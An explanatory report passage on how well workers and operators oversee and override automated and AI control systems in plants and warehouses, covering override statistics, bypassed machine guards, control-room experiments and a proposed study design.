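None of these studies compared workers before and after they learned to stop unsafe work. The closest evidence is from aviation. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises. But they report that crew resource management, the wider teamwork training that includes assertiveness training, has not been found to improve safety in aviation or elsewhere.

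They infer that assertiveness isn't enough to reduce accidents. This is plausible, given how much the crews relied on dispatchers and on colleagues who could take over. But aviation accidents are so rare that a useful course could easily have no measurable effect on them, and results for a whole programme can't show what one part contributed. The meta-analysis of safety training described earlier found a small improvement in voluntary safety behaviour, which suggests that courses can help a little.

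Havinga and colleagues recommend teaching people when to hand over work as part of learning the job, because judging this requires detailed knowledge of the task. They also suggest involving operators in planning and giving crews other ways to complete a job when they can't meet a requirement. They did not test these suggestions. For the reactor, an instructor could teach switching to the conventional controller as an ordinary operating skill and have every new operator practice it several times during normal operation.

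To test a course properly, companies would need to choose at random which crews took it first, then put all the crews through a simulated hazard while a supervisor pressed them to continue. If the course raised the share of crews that stopped work from 40% to 60%, a study would need about 100 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few plants have that many, so several companies would need to pool their results. As in the reactor operators' test, some scenarios should contain no hazard.

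### How to read a low count

In an IRMI article, a safety manager at a construction company said a stop-work policy was one reason for the company's improved safety record, but he could not recall anyone stopping work in the roughly ten years since he had joined. He knew of many conversations between workers about safety, so informal pauses may have made formal stops unnecessary. Workers may also have been afraid to stop, or may have stopped without anyone telling him.

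A count of stops can't distinguish these explanations, as three imaginary plants show.

| In one year | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations in which workers should have stopped | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Times they stopped | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Stops recorded | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Times they carried on | 1 | 36 | 8 |

Plants A, B and C each report four stops, but for different reasons. Plant A has few hazards. At Plant B, workers either fail to notice the danger or are afraid to act. At Plant C, workers usually stop unsafe work but seldom fill in the form to report it.

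High counts are just as ambiguous. Eric Bertolet, a contractor's safety manager, told SHRM and Safety+Health that frequent use of stop-work authority points to larger safety problems. At the water utility, however, frequent stops were a sign that people could easily rearrange their work. Both interpretations could be right, because Bertolet was talking about formal stops in response to danger, while the utility's figures consist mostly of changes to how work was done.

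To tell the three plants apart, a company first needs to estimate how many hazards there were without relying on workers' reports. Observers could accompany a random sample of jobs, as Havinga did, and compare the stops they see with the official record. The company could also survey workers anonymously about the last time they thought a job should stop, what they did and what happened to them afterwards. It could then check whether people who stopped work later lost bonuses, shifts or contracts.

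It is easier to check whether workers intervene when they supervise industrial AI than when they weld or dig, because the system can record the conditions continuously. Suppose the reactor's log shows 30 temperature rises in a year that met the plant's written threshold for capping the feed, and operators capped it during six of them. The plant could then ask operators about the other 24 and find out whether they had missed the rise, had a good reason to wait or were worried about the consequences of acting. The log would not help with faults that no sensor measured, such as the thinning section of pipe at Richmond.

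## Whether workers overrule automated systems in practice

By logging every override, a plant can measure how often its operators overrule the AI, but not whether they overrule it in the right cases or whether the process runs better afterwards. The table shows why the count alone means little, using three invented control rooms. Each receives 1,000 settings from an AI controller, 10 of which are harmful.

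| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings overridden | 200 | 200 | 12 |
| Harmful settings overridden | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Harmful settings corrected in time | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Operators in rooms 1 and 2 override 20% of settings. Those in room 1 catch two harmful settings, the same number they would catch on average by overriding at random, so their high override rate doesn't show that they are vigilant. Those in room 2 recognise nearly every harmful setting, but they have little control because their corrections usually take effect too late. Operators in room 3 override about 1% of settings and prevent most of the harm, but a manager who saw only the first row might think they were complacent.

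*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which corresponds to the last row. Most evidence from industry corresponds to the first row.

### Control loops left in manual

A control loop measures a quantity such as flow or temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference, or error. In most loops, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller calculates the adjustment from the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

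*Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (Desborough and Miller, 2002) describes data that Honeywell collected over two years from 26,000 PID controllers in refineries, chemical plants, paper mills and similar sites. Desborough and Miller classed 36% of the controllers as "open loop", meaning the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data. They rated 16% as excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor.

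The 36% is not an override rate, because it includes controllers stuck at a limit and some that belong in manual, such as one that operates a bypass only during start-up. Elsewhere, Desborough and Miller say operators had taken almost 30% of the controllers out of automatic control. Even that figure counts controllers rather than decisions, so a loop that someone switched to manual five years earlier counts the same as one switched that morning.

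Operators often had good reasons for running controllers in manual. Many of these controllers were obsolete, or an operating problem prevented anyone from returning them to automatic. Half of the controllers still working were only fair or poor, which generally meant that they responded sluggishly or made the process swing. An operator may well be right to switch off a controller that keeps swinging the flow up and down. But Desborough and Miller add that these interventions often make a plant easier to run while moving it further from its most economical settings.

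Honeywell sells control systems, and the paper argues for software that monitors them, so the company had an interest in finding poor performance. But its figure resembles an older one. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), an executive at Techmation said that 30% of loops ran in manual mode, and a 2001 British report identified those loops as a primary source of operating losses. Some of these losses presumably came from faulty valves and sensors that would have caused trouble in automatic mode too.

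Operators also overrode model predictive control, a more advanced kind of software that uses a mathematical model of the process to set the targets of many PID controllers at once. This makes it the older technology most similar to the AI controllers discussed here. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of these model predictive controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by narrowing the limits within which the software could act. A controller limited in this way stays switched on, so a log that recorded only switches to manual would not show the override.

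*Best practices improve control system performance*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that advanced controllers were running 86% of the time in a Shell survey and 77% of the time in a study of ethylene plants. They were off for the equivalent of about 51 and 84 days a year. These figures don't separate time when an operator had switched off a controller they distrusted from time when an engineer was repairing it.

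All this evidence predates today's learned controllers, and plants have probably replaced much of the equipment in the Honeywell sample. The findings still matter for any AI that sends targets to PID controllers. If a third of those controllers were in manual mode, the targets sent to them would not reach the valves, even though nobody had overridden the AI itself.

### Bypassed machine guards

An interlock stops a machine when someone opens its guard. A worker who bridges the interlock switch to keep the machine running overrides that automatic decision with their own. Unlike a changed setting, this override also applies every later time the guard is opened, even when someone else is using the machine.

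Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed 940 people for Germany's industrial accident insurers (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). About two-thirds were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had disabled almost 37% of machine guards. An English summary, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), divides this into 14% disabled permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are estimates by people with relevant experience, not inspection counts, and the companies' own safety specialists put the total at just under a third.

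The same project examined 202 cases of bypassed guards in metalworking companies, which inspectors had found on routine visits or workers had pointed out. Obvious bypasses were more likely to be included than hidden ones, but the sample gives a better idea of why people disable guards. About a quarter of the operators said disabling the guard let them work faster. Others wanted to see the workpiece, clear faults more efficiently or set up the machine more quickly.

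Where workers had bypassed a guard for automatic running or for setting up, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the task with the guard working. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the company how to bypass the guard.

Workers often left a guard disabled after they no longer had a good reason to. In 69% of cases in which they had disabled a guard for a particular task, they left it disabled when the machine returned to automatic running, although they could usually have restored it quickly. About 5% of operators did not know that the guard on their machine was disabled.

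The machines in the sample had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near accidents, though Apfeld and colleagues caution that the bypass was not always the only cause. Inspectors and safety specialists rated the added danger at 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who often work without a guard and come to no harm conclude that doing so is safe. Operators who override an AI could similarly conclude that overriding is safe, because most mistaken overrides do no visible damage.

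The insurers' research institute repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, 839 respondents estimated that workers had disabled guards on 27.2% of machines. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The two surveys don't establish that the practice has declined, because the later one covered many industries and asked about machines instead of guards. Still, 57% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years, and 19% thought it had become more common.

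Respondents most often associated bypassing guards with fault-finding (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%). Half knew of a case where a superior was aware of the bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had disabled guards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines are hard to use with the guards in place.

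AI could remove some of the motives for bypassing safeguards. When asked how to prevent bypassing, 72% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, which include cameras that can tell people from machinery. A robot cell with such a camera might keep running when a pallet enters and stop only for a person. But if the camera mistook shadows for people, workers would have a new reason to disable it.

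### Packers who chose a bigger box

In warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides summarising the study, roughly three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer.

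Sun and colleagues distinguish two motives for deviating from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that an item is fragile or that its listed dimensions are wrong. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit only if each is turned a particular way. The algorithm's solution may be correct in theory but take too long to carry out.

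They then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a field experiment, the company randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the packages the model flagged, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The experiment is unusual in this field because it used random assignment and measured an outcome. It shows that poor instructions led to some overrides, and that changing the instructions saved time. It does not show that forbidding overrides would have saved time, since a packer whose items did not fit would still have needed a bigger box. It also does not show how often workers were right.

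The original algorithm used conventional optimisation, and the journal accepted the paper in 2020, so the data are at least six years old. A bad choice of box wastes cardboard and time, and the worker finds out within seconds whether the items fit. The reactor operator may wait an hour to learn whether she was right to cap the feed, and if the temperature levels off, she may never know whether it would have done so without the cap.

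### Control rooms with AI support

Experiments in simulated control rooms come closer to her job. Researchers in CISC, a European project on AI in safety-critical work, divided 92 volunteers equally among four versions of a simulated formaldehyde plant. The versions differed in how they ranked alarms and in whether people followed procedures on paper, on a screen or with help from an AI. Each group handled three events of increasing complexity.

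*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an AI system in which one model predicted a failure and gave its cause before the alarm sounded. Another calculated the exact value for the controller, which the operator had to type in by hand.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues found in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that AI decision support could improve people's performance and reduce their mental workload. But people using it tended to be less aware of the state of the process, perhaps because they relied too much on the system's guidance. An operator who has repeatedly followed correct instructions from the AI may understand the plant less well when an instruction is wrong.

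Because a person enters every value in a system of this kind, a plant could easily misread the log as showing that she decided on each one, when she might only have copied the AI's number. An entry counts as an override only if it differs from the recommendation, so the log needs to record both the recommended value and the entered one.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) used data from the same kind of simulator to test whether operators' behaviour could predict correct responses to alarms. Using two statistical models, it identified some behavioural measures that did, and it suggests that supervisors could use them to offer help in time. Operators might accept being monitored this way if it brought a second person to help at the screen, but probably not if the results went on their record.

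People who perform better with a helpful AI might still follow a harmful recommendation. To test whether they would reject one, researchers must have the AI give some wrong advice, as the spacecraft experiments did with an older kind of aid. They would also need experienced operators and sessions long enough for attention to wander.

### When the intervention does the harm

An unnecessary shutdown of the reactor loses most of a day's production and requires an extra start-up, a procedure that people rarely practise. In Frank and Kluge's experiment, even the students who had rehearsed the start-up by hand made about a quarter of the possible mistakes. Shutting down is still the right choice when the danger is serious enough, but a rule of "if in doubt, stop" has these drawbacks for a chemical process.

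Disabling protection is usually worse, because it may remove the last working safeguard. German safety specialists' experience suggests that bypassed guards cause about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, according to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022). This figure also depends on judgements about cause, since some of these workers might have been injured even with the guard in place. At the reactor, the equivalent would be a technician bridging the automatic trip because it has stopped production twice without good reason.

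A wrong correction can turn a small problem into a serious one, as it did at Three Mile Island when operators turned off the emergency pumps. More often, the damage builds up through several reasonable steps. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case in which a night-shift operator changes how strongly a controller reacts, choosing a setting that suits a plant running at full output in cool weather. The next morning, when the goal is to save energy, the controller sets off one alarm after another. The day operator, who doesn't know about the change, switches the controller to manual. He adjusts the process by hand for the rest of his shift, which wastes energy and distracts him from his other work.

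Neither operator was careless. A note at shift handover would have helped, but telling them to be more vigilant would not have. The same could happen if a reactor's feed is temporarily capped and the next operator mistakes the cap for a fault in the AI.

People can also make an accurate system worse by wrongly overriding it many times, as the circuit-board inspectors who saw only the AI's score did.

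### Restricting overrides or keeping them

If people often overrule a system that is right, an employer might reasonably limit their power to do so. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied staff who could change prices set by an algorithm at one of Europe's largest e-commerce companies. In two field experiments with around 700,000 products, some human changes improved the company's results and others harmed them. Software could predict which changes would be harmful, so the company could block those and still benefit from its staff's knowledge.

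This is a better argument for restricting overrides than the claim that AI is more accurate on average, because it supports keeping the good overrides. But blocking a price change costs at most some profit, while wrongly blocking one override in a plant may do more harm than allowing dozens of mistaken ones.

The careful operator in the earlier example overrode nine harmful settings and 40 sound ones. Each mistaken override lost 10 minutes of production, while each harmful setting that went through lost 20 hours. A filter that blocked 90% of her mistaken overrides and only 10% of her correct ones would prevent 36 mistaken overrides, saving 360 minutes. It would also block an average of 0.9 correct overrides, losing 1,080 minutes. The plant would lose a net 720 minutes of production by using the filter, even though most engineers would consider it accurate.

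The filter would also be least reliable when operators most need to override. It learns from past overrides, and a raw material that is new to the controller is probably new to the filter too. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study at a large retailer, suggests that human judgement is most valuable in these conditions. Managers improved on a model's forecasts by selectively overriding it when past data were limited or the situation was highly uncertain. They could make the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had misaligned incentives.

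An employer can set different rules for different overrides. The rules should depend mainly on whether the action moves the process towards a safe state or away from one, and how easily someone can reverse it. At the reactor, the employer could let the operator cap the feed without asking anyone, but require a second person's agreement to raise it above the AI's target. It could also prevent anyone from disabling the trip from the control room, and require technicians to stop the unit before bypassing the trip for testing.

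Even these rules need exceptions, since cutting the feed is the wrong response to some faults. Engineers would have to list those faults, and the operator would have to know them.

Herrmann argues that if users routinely have to intervene, the company should replace or reconfigure the AI. The warehouse experiment partly supports him, since workers departed from the instructions less often once the instructions anticipated what they would do. But a company can also lower its override rate by making the override button harder to find, so it should check that the AI's errors have fallen too.

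### A study that would fill the gap

None of the studies described here measured whether people intervene when an employer has formally assigned them to oversee AI under a law such as the AI Act. The Act's duty to assign them starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and water and energy suppliers will be among the first employers it covers. Researchers could start in these suppliers' control rooms in 2027 and collect data before and after the duty begins.

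A comparison over time would also need a control group, because suppliers will change their models and companies will replace staff. With 40 control rooms, for example, researchers could choose 20 at random to prepare their overseers early, with written authority, practice handling faults and a second person to call. The other 20 would do the same six months later, and the researchers would compare the two groups in the meantime.

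*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring whether people detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the agreed procedures, and how the system performs in the long term. The report comes from a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, who also discussed combining quantitative and qualitative methods as one option.

Override logs would show how often people intervene. They should record each AI output, the readings on the screen, the model version and every human change, including narrowed limits, silenced alarms and bypassed safeguards. Engineers would then judge all the overridden settings and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which were which, because they might otherwise assume that an override meant the setting was wrong.

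Researchers could test whether people intervene in the right cases by introducing faults on purpose, known as seeded faults. Serious faults should be introduced in a simulator. On a live system, researchers could use small errors that cannot take the process outside its normal range, with an engineer ready to remove them. They should include an equal number of periods with no fault, to see whether operators are better at telling faults from normal operation or just more suspicious. Operators would have to know that some faults that year would be deliberate, which would probably make them more alert than usual, so the results would be closer to a best case.

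If each room had ten seeded faults, each group would have 200. Results from the same room tend to be alike because the same few people work there. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between faults in one room, the 200 would provide about as much information as 105 independent faults. That would be enough to detect a rise in the share of faults caught from 60% to 80%, which requires about 82 independent faults per group, but not a rise from 60% to 70%.

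Outcomes are the hardest to measure, since nobody sees what would have happened without the override. Researchers could replay each event in a simulator with the AI's original setting and compare the result with the operator's. They should count lost output, waste, damage and equipment trips, whether the override or the AI caused them. Injuries would be too rare to compare over a year, so a study of this size could not show that oversight prevents them.

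Anonymous interviews would help explain why nobody corrected some faults. An operator may have missed the fault, noticed it but felt unsure, decided that the AI would recover, or feared having to justify a stop. Each would need a different remedy, but the log would look the same. People from outside the company should do the interviews within a few days of the fault and publish only combined results, because in a room with five operators, a shift date is enough to identify someone.

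The researchers should report separately how often workers overrode the system, what share of faults they caught, what share of sound settings they changed, and the outcomes. Suppose both groups overrode 2% of settings, but the rooms that prepared early caught 80% of the seeded faults and the others caught 60%. A regulator who asked only how often workers overrode the system would conclude that the preparation had made no difference.
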